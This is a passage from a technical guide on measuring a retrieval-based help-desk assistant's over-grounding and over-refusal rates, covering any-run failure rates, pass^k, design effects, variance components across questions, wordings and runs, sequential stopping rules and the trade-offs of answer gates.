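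Copying doesn't prevent over-grounding, however. If the help-desk assistant answered the annual-plan question by copying "refunds within 14 days of payment" from the monthly page, an annotator who compared the reply with that page would find every word supported. Nahal's own list of failures includes a question about who invented backpropagation, for which the search returned an unrelated passage that barely passed the gate.

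The documents also usually cover questions of this kind, and the system refused none of them in the main test. The over-grounding rate counts only runs with insufficient evidence, and the audit may have included hardly any such runs.

Nahal reports agreement between the annotators of κ = 0.81, which is hard to reconcile with the final count of zero in every category. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance, and it would be zero or undefined if either annotator had flagged nothing. A value of 0.81 therefore means that both flagged some responses and mostly agreed on which. The annotators may have settled the flags by discussion, or κ may come from other data, but the paper doesn't explain.

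### Two systems with the same failure rate

Two hypothetical systems are tested on 50 questions, all with insufficient evidence. System A fails on the same 5 questions every time and never on the other 45. System B has a one-in-ten chance of failing each time it answers any of the questions. Both fail on 10 percent of runs on average, but after ten runs of each question, System A will have failed at least once on 5 questions and System B on about 33.

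Two rates are needed to tell these systems apart. If question i fails with probability pᵢ, and there are N questions:

- **Per-run failure rate** = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N
- **Any-run failure rate over k runs** = the average over all questions of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

Over ten runs, System A has an any-run rate of 10 percent and System B has one of 65 percent. Any system with a per-run rate of 10 percent must fall within that range. The any-run rate is lowest when each question either always fails or never fails, and highest when failures are spread evenly across questions.

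The per-run rate predicts how many customers will get an over-grounded answer, provided the suite resembles what customers ask. The any-run rate shows how many questions the problem affects. System A's team can look at what five questions have in common, while System B's team probably needs to change something that affects every answer, such as the gate or the temperature.

An any-run rate can't be interpreted without the number of runs. System B's rate is 41 percent over five runs and 96 percent over 30. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* describes a Gemini report that counts a challenge as solved if at least one of N attempts succeeds, with N between 5 and 30 depending on the challenge's complexity. Because N varies, a rate calculated this way combines several different measures.

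### The link to pass^k

Researchers who test AI agents often report the any-run rate in another form. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If a run passes whenever it doesn't over-ground, then:

any-run failure rate over k runs = 1 − pass^k

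The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming tasks, where a tester can pick out a working solution. It would be badly misleading for a help desk, since System B has a pass@10 of almost 100 percent but a pass^10 of 35 percent.

Comparing pass^k at different values of k shows roughly whether a system's failures are spread evenly across tasks or concentrated in some of them. In Yao and colleagues' retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded on a single attempt about 61 percent of the time and on all eight attempts about 25 percent of the time. If every task had had the same 61 percent chance of success, it would have succeeded on all eight only 0.61⁸, or about 2 percent, of the time. The agent must therefore have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. GPT-4o is now an old model, but papers such as *CAST* (2026) still use the measure.

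To estimate the any-run rate for k runs from a larger number n, it is tempting to put the observed failure rate into 1 − (1 − p̂)^k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows in simulations that this shortcut is biased. For a question that truly fails 10 percent of the time, the any-run rate over ten runs is 65 percent, but the shortcut applied to 20 runs gives 57 percent on average. Yao and colleagues use an unbiased estimate. With f failures in n runs, it becomes:

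estimated any-run rate = 1 − C(n − f, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no failure. With 2 failures in 20 runs and k = 10, a choice contains no failure only if both failures are among the ten runs left out, which happens with probability 10/20 × 9/19, or 0.237. The estimated chance of at least one failure in ten runs is therefore 1 − 0.237, or about 76 percent. The team calculates this for each question and averages the results.

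### How false alarms add up

Suppose a team runs 50 questions ten times each and gets these results:

| Flagged failures in ten runs | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |

The judge flagged 50 of 500 runs, a per-run rate of 10 percent. It flagged at least one run for 20 of the 50 questions, an any-run rate of 40 percent.

A judge that wrongly flags 3 percent of acceptable answers could account for much of the any-run rate. Even if the system never failed, the chance of at least one false flag in ten runs would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 percent, which is about 13 of the 50 questions. If a person read the 13 runs that were the only ones flagged for their questions and found that the judge was wrong about all of them, the per-run rate would fall from 10 to 7.4 percent, but the any-run rate would fall from 40 to 14 percent.

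The 26 percent assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge tends to repeat a mistake on the same question, the false flags fall on fewer questions and the any-run rate is lower, down to 3 percent if every mistake repeats on all ten runs. The earlier correction for judge error therefore works for the per-run rate but not for the any-run rate, which also depends on how the mistakes are spread across questions. The simplest remedy is for people to read every flagged run before the team reports an any-run rate, which here means reading 50 replies instead of 500.

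Missed failures usually distort the any-run rate less. If a question fails on eight runs out of ten, the judge can miss several of those failures and the question still counts as failed.

### How much 500 runs are worth

The 500 runs in this example are not independent evidence about how the assistant treats customers' questions. Two questions failed all ten times and accounted for 20 of the 50 failures, but running each of them once would have revealed almost as much.

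The variance of the measured rate shows the size of the problem. Let σ_b² be the variance of the true failure rates between questions, and let σ_w² be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is the variance between runs of the same question. With N questions and k runs of each:

variance = (σ_b² + σ_w²/k) / N

More runs reduce only the second term. Now let ρ, the intraclass correlation, be the share of the total variance that lies between questions:

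ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Substituting ρ into the first formula gives:

variance = (σ_b² + σ_w²)/(Nk) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The first part is the variance the estimate would have if all Nk runs were independent. The part in square brackets is the design effect, which survey statisticians developed for samples that come in groups. For System A, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 10, so 500 runs give only as much information as 50 independent runs. For System B, ρ is 0, so all 500 runs count as independent.

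At ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 500 runs give about as much information as 91 independent ones. More runs of the same 50 questions could not raise that number above 100.

A team can estimate ρ from its own results. In the example, the variance of the 50 observed failure rates is 0.0506. The average of p̂(1 − p̂), multiplied by k/(k − 1) to correct for the small number of runs, gives a σ_w² of 0.0449. Subtracting a tenth of σ_w² from 0.0506 leaves a σ_b² of 0.0461, so ρ is 0.0461/(0.0461 + 0.0449), or about 0.51.

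Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured ρ for programming problems in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026). They ran 16 models on 99 recent problems, five times with each of two prompts. The median ρ was 0.74, and individual models ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 percent of the problems. Over-grounding could be more or less consistent than that, so these values can't replace a team's own measurements.

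*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) warns against lowering the temperature to make results steadier. In its example, the questions' success rates at T = 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and greedy decoding (T = 0) turns each rate into either 0 or 1. This removes the variance between runs but triples the variance between questions. For 50 such questions, the standard error is 4.5 percentage points with ten runs each at T = 1, and 7.1 points at T = 0 regardless of the number of runs.

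### These questions or questions like them

How wide the interval should be depends on which questions the team wants a failure rate for. If it wants the rate for these 50 questions only, for example because its regulator cares about them, differences between questions add no error and the variance is only σ_w²/(Nk). More often, the 50 questions represent the thousands that customers might ask, and the choice of questions is the main source of uncertainty.

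For the example suite, with its per-run rate of 10 percent, the intervals are:

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| For these 50 questions only | 0.9 points | 8.1% to 11.9% |
| Treating the 500 runs as independent | 1.3 points | 7.4% to 12.6% |
| For customers' questions in general | 3.2 points | 3.8% to 16.2% |

The middle row is the easiest to produce in a spreadsheet, but it is not the right answer to either question. Zhou and colleagues found the same with real models, where the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard were too close to separate.

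### Clustered errors, resampling and the beta-binomial model

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat all runs of a question as one group. With s for the result of a run (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) and s̄ for the overall rate, the formula is:

SE = √[Σ over questions of (Σ over runs of (s − s̄))²] / (Nk)

The inner sum adds up a question's deviations before squaring them, so ten failures on one question raise the standard error far more than one failure on each of ten questions. When every question has the same number of runs, an easier method gives almost the same result: the standard deviation of the 50 questions' failure rates, divided by √50. In the example, the formula gives 3.1 points and the easier method gives 3.2.

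Resampling, or bootstrapping, gives a similar interval by simulation. The computer draws 50 times at random from the 50 questions, with replacement, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all ten runs of each question it draws, calculates the failure rate, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95 percent of those rates form the interval, which for the example is roughly 4.5 to 17 percent. The interval is lopsided because the result depends heavily on how often the three worst questions are drawn. Drawing individual runs instead of whole questions would again make the interval too narrow.

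Both methods need a fair number of questions. Miller considers the normal approximation good enough for large suites and the bootstrap mostly unnecessary. Bowyer and colleagues, replying to him, simulated suites with 3 to 100 questions and found that both methods gave intervals that were too narrow, with or without clustering. With 100 ungrouped questions, the textbook 95 percent interval contained the true value 92.5 percent of the time, a modest shortfall. The shortfall is likely to be larger for rare failures, as the 81 percent in the earlier example suggests.

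The proposed alternative for grouped data is a beta-binomial model. It assumes that each question's failure rate comes from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, with mean θ and concentration d. When d is large, all questions fail at about the same rate, and when it is small, most fail either nearly always or nearly never. In this model ρ equals 1/(d + 1), so ρ = 0.5 corresponds to d = 1. The method draws many pairs of θ and d from a broad starting distribution, weights each pair by how well it predicts the observed failure counts, and computes the interval for θ from the weighted draws.

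In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, only this method was accurate at every sample size. The comparison favoured it somewhat, since they generated the data from the model it assumes. When they used starting distributions that didn't match the data, it still generally did no worse than the textbook method.

The model can also predict the any-run rate for more runs than the team has made. With θ = 0.10 and d = 1, the any-run rate is 26 percent over ten runs and 41 percent over 100. If every question failed 10 percent of the time, the rate over 100 runs would be almost 100 percent. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) use beta distributions in this way to predict how often a language model will succeed at least once in k attempts.

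The accuracy of such predictions depends on how well the model fits the data. For the example suite, the model with θ = 0.10 and d = 1 predicts that about 4 of the 50 questions would fail exactly once, but 13 did. An excess of single failures like this is a reason to suspect that the judge made errors.

The same statistical model gives a rough ρ for refusals, which are closer to over-grounding than programming is. A beta distribution that matches Broadwater's results for three replies per prompt at temperature 0 has a ρ of about 0.8. The tests covered four language models, so part of this value reflects differences between them, and ρ is probably lower at higher temperatures.

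### When questions share a page

Questions can also be related. If a suite has ten questions about the monthly page, the assistant may misread that page in the same way for all of them. Wordings of the same question are even more closely related. A team should therefore group all runs of all wordings of a question together, and group by page if several questions depend on one page.

Miller gives an example from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Grouping the questions by passage raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

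Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested what happens when a suite draws on very few sources, using mathematics templates that each have many variants. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems were ten variants each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points.

Grouping the results afterwards didn't fully solve this. With ten templates, a 95 percent interval from resampling whole templates contained the true score 85 percent of the time. Qiu ran a similar test on programming tasks from a few software projects. Intervals from resampling whole projects contained the true score 53 percent of the time with two projects and never with one, because a single project contains no information about how projects differ.

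Estimating ρ from other results and widening the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect did work. For mathematics, Qiu estimated ρ from 15 separate questions and their variants, and the widened intervals contained the true score 93 to 98 percent of the time. A help desk whose test suite is based on three or four pages could use ρ from an earlier, broader suite, as long as the assistant and its settings were much the same.

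The correction was not enough for pass@16, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. With ten templates, the intervals contained the true score only 76 percent of the time. An any-run failure rate has the same mathematical form, so a team that wants a dependable one should spread its questions over many pages. Widening the interval afterwards may not make up for having too few pages.

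## Choosing how many questions, wordings and runs to test

A team that can do 1,000 runs could test 100 questions ten times each or 1,000 questions once each. If the team only wants the average failure rate, the second option gives a much better estimate, even when a question fails on some runs and not others.

### When one run per question is enough

Suppose question i fails with probability pᵢ. A single run scores 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is pᵢ. The average over all questions is therefore correct in expectation, however few runs each question gets. If 1,000 questions each fail 10 percent of the time, running each one once will produce about 100 failures, which gives the right rate even though it misses the failure on the other 900 or so.

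This works only if the test uses the deployed temperature and picks each question's wording at random from those customers use. If the team always picks the tidiest wording, it will measure the failure rate only for tidy wordings.

One run per question also gives a valid interval for customers' questions in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US government's standards agency, NIST, confirms this for ordinary test scores and adds that more runs per question can narrow the interval.

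Only repeated runs can show how often a particular question fails, or distinguish constant failures from intermittent ones. They also add precision when the set of questions is fixed, for instance by a regulator.

### How each number affects the error

With Q questions, W wordings of each question and R runs of each wording, the variance of the estimated average is:

variance = s_q²/Q + s_w²/(QW) + s_r²/(QWR)

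Here s_q² is the variance between questions (after averaging each question's failure rate over its wordings), s_w² is the variance between wordings of the same question, and s_r² is the variance between runs of the same wording. More runs shrink only the last term, more wordings shrink the last two, and more questions shrink all three.

If the variance components are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.04, they add up to 0.09, which is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result when the average failure rate, p, is 10 percent (0.10 × 0.90). The components always add up to p(1 − p), so a team that runs each question once knows the total but not the size of each component.

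| Questions | Wordings of each | Runs of each wording | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 3.00 points |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.32 points |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.95 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.90 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.10 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 points |

Repeating the same 100 questions ten times lowers the error from 3.00 to 2.32 points, while using the extra 900 runs on new questions lowers it to 0.95. With only 100 questions, the error would not fall below 1.73 points even with unlimited wordings and runs, and a team could match that by running 300 questions once each.

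The formula assumes that each question has its own set of wordings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) includes a separate term for prompt templates that every question shares, and this term shrinks only when the team adds templates. Suppose the help desk writes all its questions in one casual style, and the suite's failure rate varies between styles with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error for 1,000 questions is then about 3.1 points instead of 0.95, and adding more questions in that style would hardly reduce it.

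Confidence intervals that ignore choices shared across a sample, such as the judge and template, can become less reliable as the sample grows. Messing tested this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of model answers, using language models as judges. The ordinary 95 percent interval from one judge and one template had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, it contained the average over all the judges and templates only 78 percent of the time, because it had narrowed around the result for that one judge and template.

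### When a new question costs more than a new run

The table counts every run as the same amount of work, but a new question usually takes more work than another run of an old one, because somebody has to write it, prepare its documents and decide the expected outcome.

Let c_q be the cost of a question and c_r the cost of a run, including the judge. With one wording per question, a budget B pays for B/(c_q + R × c_r) questions. If v stands for s_q² + s_w², the variance is:

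(v + s_r²/R) × (c_q + R × c_r) / B

Multiplying this out gives four terms, of which only two depend on R. One is v × c_r × R, which grows with more runs, and the other is s_r² × c_q/R, which shrinks. The variance is lowest where their slopes cancel, at v × c_r = s_r² × c_q/R², so the best number of runs is:

R* = √[(s_r²/v) × (c_q/c_r)]

In the example, s_r² is 0.04 and v is 0.05. If a question costs as much as 20 runs, R* is √(0.8 × 20), or 4. These are the results for a budget equal to the cost of 2,400 runs:

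| Runs per question | Questions the budget allows | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 | 2.81 points |
| 2 | 109 | 2.53 points |
| 4 | 100 | 2.45 points |
| 10 | 80 | 2.60 points |

The error changes little near the best value, R*, so rough cost estimates are good enough. If adding a question costs nothing beyond its runs, R* falls below 1, and one run per question is best.

The same method covers wordings. If each wording costs c_w to write and check, then:

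W* = √[(s_w²/s_q²) × (c_q/c_w)] and R* = √[(s_r²/s_w²) × (c_w/c_r)]

If adding a wording uses as much of the budget as two runs, and adding a question still uses as much as 20, the calculation gives about 2.6 wordings per question with two runs each, which a team would round to three. If the team can take wordings from past customer messages with almost no effect on the budget, every extra run should use a new wording.

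### How much repetition gains in practice

Zhou and colleagues derived the same formula for R* and measured how much repetition could gain in their five-run tests on 99 programming problems. Most runs used a temperature of 0.3, and LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, judged every solution automatically. The group defines a variance ceiling, the largest factor by which unlimited runs could reduce the variance compared with a single run:

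ceiling = (v + s_r²)/v = 1/ρ

With one wording per question, ρ is the intraclass correlation from the earlier calculation. For the 14 models with consistent settings, the median ceiling was 1.34. Because an interval's width depends on the square root of the variance, unlimited runs would narrow it by only 14 percent for the median model and 23 percent for the most variable one. In the help-desk example, the ceiling is 0.09/0.05, or 1.8, so more runs could narrow the interval by about 25 percent at most.

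The group estimates that five runs per problem would be the best choice only if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. It limits these estimates to code generation at one low temperature. Most of its problems were either easy or nearly impossible for a given model, so results varied little between runs. A help desk system that runs at T = 1 and gets many borderline questions could gain more from repeated runs.

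Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, provide figures for systems that search and use tools. They tested eight model set-ups on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents, with 64 runs of each question. They also ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, on the three difficulty levels of GAIA, a test of tasks that need reasoning and tools. The ceilings and the possible gains follow from their values of ρ:

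| Test | ρ | Ceiling | Most that repetition can narrow an interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.59–0.95 | 1.05–1.71 | 2–23% |
| FRAMES | 0.50–0.74 | 1.4–2.0 | 14–30% |
| GAIA | 0.30–0.77 | 1.3–3.3 | 12–45% |

The extreme GAIA value comes from GPT-4o on the hardest level, where it got 6.6 percent of answers right. All these figures concern accuracy. Some of the variation between runs may not come from the models' answers, because Mustahsan and colleagues counted timeouts as wrong and didn't check how consistent their judge was. Still, repeating runs probably helps more with systems that search than it did with the programming problems.

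Questions on different subjects can have different variance components even when their average scores match. NIST compared two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83 percent. The models answered individual questions more consistently when they were about simple tables than when they were about formal logic, but the table questions varied more in difficulty. A help desk might therefore need separate variance estimates for refund questions and technical ones.

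Temperature also changes how much of the variation comes from differences between questions and how much from differences between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The total variation was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but the larger part shifted from variation between questions to variation between runs at the higher temperature.

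Repeating runs helps more when comparing two systems on the same questions, because differences in question difficulty largely cancel out. In Wang's example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 6 points when each model answers each problem once and the results aren't matched by problem. Either matching the results or averaging many runs lowers it to about 4, and doing both lowers it to 1 or 2. A team comparing two gates may therefore want more runs per question than one measuring a single rate.

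Messing's test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, shows the value of adding new templates once every question has been used. At every budget, running each question three times with the same template gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on a pilot. Running as many questions as possible once each worked well until all 200 had been used, but then the error stopped falling. The pilot-based plan then added new templates and ended with about half that error, even though templates accounted for only 2.7 percent of the variance in Messing's main breakdown.

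### Starting with a pilot

Separating all three components requires at least two wordings of each question and two runs of each wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance the same way but has only one run per wording, so its estimate for wording includes any variation between runs and is an upper bound.

Suppose the help desk pilots 50 questions in this way, for a total of 200 runs. It can calculate the components in order:

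1. For each wording, take p̂(1 − p̂), average the results over all wordings, and multiply by R/(R − 1) to get s_r². With two runs, only wordings that passed once and failed once contribute. If 8 of the 100 wordings did so, the average is 0.02 and s_r² is 0.04.
2. Calculate the variance between the two wordings' failure rates within each question, average it over the questions, and subtract s_r²/2. If the average is 0.04, s_w² is 0.02.
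3. Calculate the variance between the questions' average failure rates, and subtract s_w²/2 and s_r²/4. If the variance is 0.05, s_q² is 0.03.

A component can come out negative by chance, in which case the team should set it to zero.

Without the subtractions, estimates of ρ from few runs tend to be too high. Mustahsan and colleagues report that ρ takes 8 to 32 runs to settle. For GPT-4o on GAIA's easiest level, their estimate fell from 0.65 with two runs to 0.56 with 64. But their formula counts some of the variation between runs as variance between questions, and this alone would make a true value of 0.56 look like about 0.64 with two runs.

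Zhou and colleagues do subtract it, and they recommend a pilot of two or three runs. They estimated the ceiling from two runs on half their problems and compared it with the value for the other half. The average error was about 0.26, compared with 0.16 when they used all five runs on both halves. An error of 0.26 is large relative to the median ceiling of 1.34, but rough estimates are good enough to choose a design because designs close to the best one have nearly the same error as it does.

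A team should also calculate s_r² from individual questions, not from how much the overall score varies between runs. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, Wang found that estimates from the overall scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates from individual questions.

Mistakes by the judge can look like variation in the system. If a judge wrongly flags 3 percent of acceptable answers at random, it adds nearly 0.03 to s_r². A person should therefore read the runs for each wording that passed once and failed once. The choice of judge can matter even more. In Messing's analysis of the AILuminate safety test, terms involving the judge accounted for 73 percent of the variance. Using three judges and three prompts, with no repeated runs, cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight runs of each reduced it by only another 5 percent,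 at 120 times the cost.

A faulty wording can also distort the pilot. One of Messing's MMLU templates left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off before they gave an answer. Messing excluded the template. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts to 70 percent.

The team can then use the variance components and costs to choose the size of the full test. With three wordings per question and two runs per wording, the help desk's variance is (0.03 + 0.02/3 + 0.04/6)/Q, so a standard error of 2 percentage points requires about 110 questions, or 660 runs. If the system hasn't changed, the 50 pilot questions can count towards the 110 once the team has added a third wording to each.

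### Adding runs where the result is close

Six runs per question are enough to estimate the average but not to make a decision about a single question. Suppose the help desk won't release the assistant if it over-grounds on more than 20 percent of runs of any common question. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a suitable rule, under which the system passes if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the threshold, fails if it all lies on the other, and otherwise gets an inconclusive result. In one of the paper's examples, 200 runs with a pass rate of 90 percent give an interval of 85.3 to 93.5 percent, so the system narrowly passes a threshold of 85 percent.

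*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary interval keeps its stated coverage only if the number of runs is fixed beforehand. Adding runs to an inconclusive result until the interval clears the threshold breaks this condition. If a question's true rate is exactly at the threshold, a 95 percent interval checked once will exclude that rate about 5 percent of the time. If the team checks after each of five equal batches, the chance that at least one interval excludes it is about 14 percent.

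A simple solution is to fix the number of checks in advance and divide the 5 percent among them. With two checks, each uses a 97.5 percent interval, which means setting z to 2.24 in the Wilson formula. For one wording of a question and a threshold of 20 percent, the rule becomes:

| | Clear the question | Send it for repair | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 30 runs | 0 or 1 failures | 11 or more | Run it 90 more times |
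| After 120 runs in total | 14 or fewer | 34 or more | Report it as undecided |

A question that fails on 2 percent of runs has an 88 percent chance of clearing the first check, and one that fails on 60 percent almost always goes to repair at that check. The extra 90 runs therefore go mostly to close cases, which *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) describes as the main advantage of testing in stages. A question with a true failure rate of exactly 20 percent has only about a 2 percent chance of being cleared.

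Teams that want to check results after every run can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stay valid however often they check. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) prefers Bayesian methods, whose conclusions don't depend on the reason for stopping. It warns that the stopping decision can become invalid if the team chooses questions adaptively or the model changes during the test. With a hosted model, a team should therefore run both batches close together and confirm that the version hasn't changed.

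A team can't get the threshold from statistics. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that choosing an acceptable margin often requires knowledge of the subject, and that the stopping point may differ if the team repeats the test. The team should write down the threshold, the number of checks and the size of each batch before the first run.

The suite's overall failure rate should include only the runs that the team planned for every question at the start, not the extra runs. Pooling the extra runs would give a borderline question up to four times the weight of one that stopped after 30 runs. Averaging by question would make the weights equal, but a question that stops early because it had few failures would still tend to look better than it is.

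## What happens to refusals when a gate is tightened

A strict enough gate will always stop the help-desk assistant from over-grounding, but it will also make the assistant refuse some customers whose questions the help pages do answer. How many it refuses depends mainly on how well the gate's check separates their questions from the ones the pages don't answer.

### What each kind of gate checks

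| Gate | What it checks | What it tends to let through | What it tends to refuse wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the search score | Whether the passages resemble the question | The monthly page for the annual-plan question | Questions worded unlike the page that answers them |
| Sufficiency check before the model writes | Whether an answer follows from the passages | Passages with a small gap, such as a rule for one kind of plan | Questions whose answer takes two pages to work out |
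| Support check on the finished draft | Whether the passages support the draft's claims | Claims that the draft only implies | Correct answers phrased very differently from the page |
| Instruction to answer only from the documents | Nothing separately, since the model decides as it writes | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

The first three gates produce a decision that a team can record and adjust. An instruction has no threshold, so a team can only reword it and test again.

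A support check can cause over-refusal even when it works perfectly. Suppose the assistant has both refund pages and mistakenly drafts "14 days" for an annual plan. The check correctly rejects the draft, but the annual-plan page supports a different answer. If the system then declines, it refuses a question it could have answered. It should let the model try again before declining.

### Why a higher threshold costs answers

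Suppose a gate scores every question from 0 to 100 and lets the assistant answer if the score reaches a threshold, t. Questions with sufficient evidence average 70 and the others average 50. Both groups form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so the curves overlap. If the assistant answers everything the gate lets through, the two rates are:

over-grounding rate = 1 − Φ((t − 50)/10)

over-refusal rate = Φ((t − 70)/10)

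Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The last column of the table shows a better score, which averages 80 for questions with sufficient evidence and still averages 50 for the others.

| Threshold | Over-grounding rate | Over-refusal rate | Over-refusal rate with the better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 55 | 31% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 60 | 16% | 16% | 2% |
| 65 | 7% | 31% | 7% |
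| 70 | 2% | 50% | 16% |

Raising the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other, because it moves the dividing line without moving the curves. Only a score that separates the curves further can lower both rates. Both are 16 percent with the original score at a threshold of 60, and 7 percent with the better score at a threshold of 65.

The trade-off at each step also depends on how many of the customers' questions have sufficient evidence. Suppose 900 of 1,000 do. Raising the original threshold from 50 to 55 prevents about 19 over-grounded answers and refuses 40 more of those 900 questions, or about two refusals for each over-grounded answer prevented. Raising it from 60 to 65 prevents only 9 and refuses 135 more, or about 15 for each. If only half of the questions had sufficient evidence, going from 60 to 65 would add fewer than two such refusals for each over-grounded answer prevented.

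### Error against the share of questions answered

Researchers often plot this trade-off as a curve of error against coverage. Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers, and error is the share of those answers that are wrong or, for this purpose, over-grounded. With 900 good questions in 1,000 and the original score, the curve passes through these points:

| Threshold | Questions answered | Answers that are over-grounded |
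|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 93% | 5.4% |
| 60 | 77% | 2.1% |
| 70 | 45% | 0.5% |

The curve doesn't show whether the system declined the right questions. At a threshold of 60, the system declines 227 questions, 143 of which had sufficient evidence, so nearly two-thirds of its refusals are over-refusals. A team should therefore report both rates alongside the curve.

If a score carries no information, the curve is flat, since declining questions at random leaves the error rate unchanged. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) describes a test on medical questions in which a gate based on agreement among five sampled answers did no better than declining at random. With no gate, 33.0 percent of answers were wrong. When the gate declined the 20 percent of questions with the least agreement, 33.8 percent of the remaining answers were wrong. Julka had switched off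 the system's fallback searches, so many questions came with no usable passages, and the model gave the same wrong answer from memory all five times.

A gate that checked for contradictions between the answer and the passages did better, with 26.9 percent of answers wrong at the same coverage. But much of that gain came from a default setting. When a search found nothing, the check returned a neutral score, which ranked below the scores of well-supported answers. Declining whenever a search found nothing would probably have caught most of the same errors.

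### Why borderline questions flip

The score itself may vary between runs, for example because a model produces it or because the searches differ. Suppose the annual-plan question, with only the monthly page, has an average score of 58 and a standard deviation of 4 between runs. With a threshold of 60, it passes on 31 percent of runs, so the over-grounded answer appears in some runs and not others, even if the model would write the same draft every time.

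Raising the threshold to 65 lowers that to 4 percent but makes responses to other questions less consistent. The assistant used to refuse one question, which has sufficient evidence and an average score of 68, on 2 percent of runs. It now refuses that question on 23 percent, so customers who ask it won't always get an answer.

Averaging several scores for each question reduces the flipping. With four independent scores, the standard deviation falls from 4 to 2, and the gate refuses that good question on 7 percent of runs instead of 23. But averaging only makes the gate more consistent, including when it is wrong. If a question without sufficient evidence scores 67 on average, it passes a threshold of 65 on 69 percent of runs with a single score and on 84 percent with the average of four.

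### Three checks at once

A team might instead require each answer to pass several checks. Each additional check stops more bad answers but also refuses more good ones. If three independent checks each let through 30 percent of bad answers, only 2.7 percent pass all three. If each also refuses 10 percent of good answers, together they refuse 27 percent.

Julka tested such a gate on 1,117 answers from six question sets. The system searched a graph of facts extracted from the documents as well as the text, and GPT-4o-mini answered each question five times at temperature 1. An answer passed if it met three conditions:

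- The five samples varied less than was typical for that question set.
- The retrieved passages did not, on balance, contradict the answer.
- The graph connected the things named in the question to those named in the answer.

The gate admitted 86 answers, or 7.7 percent, and 91.9 percent of them were correct, compared with 69.7 percent of all answers. Working back from these percentages gives the full picture:

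| | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 79 | 7 | 91.9% |
| Turned away | 699 | 332 | 67.8% |
| All answers | 778 | 339 | 69.7% |

Admitted answers were much more likely than average to be correct, but rejected answers were only slightly less likely than average to be correct. The gate rejected 90 percent of the correct answers, partly because its first condition excludes about half of the answers in every set, however good they are.

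The gate also improved accuracy by less than the rise from 69.7 to 91.9 percent suggests, because 48 of the 86 admitted answers came from RealMedQA, a clinical set on which the system was already right 94.6 percent of the time. Picking 86 answers at random, with as many from each set as the gate admitted, would have given about 81 percent correct. On the other five sets, 31 of the 38 admitted answers were correct (81.6 percent), compared with 63.4 percent of all answers in those sets. That is still a worthwhile improvement, but 38 answers are too few to measure it precisely.

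Combining the checks improved accuracy. At the same coverage, 79 of 86 answers were correct with the strict combination (91.9 percent), 76 with a blended ranking of all three scores (88.4 percent), and 70 with the agreement score alone (81.4 percent).

A gate can refuse a whole type of question. On PubMedQA, which has yes-or-no questions, the gate admitted none of the 100 answers, although 73 were correct. The graph check needs a named thing in the answer, and "yes" doesn't contain one. For the same reason, this gate would decline "Do you refund annual plans?" even if the help desk had a page that answered it.

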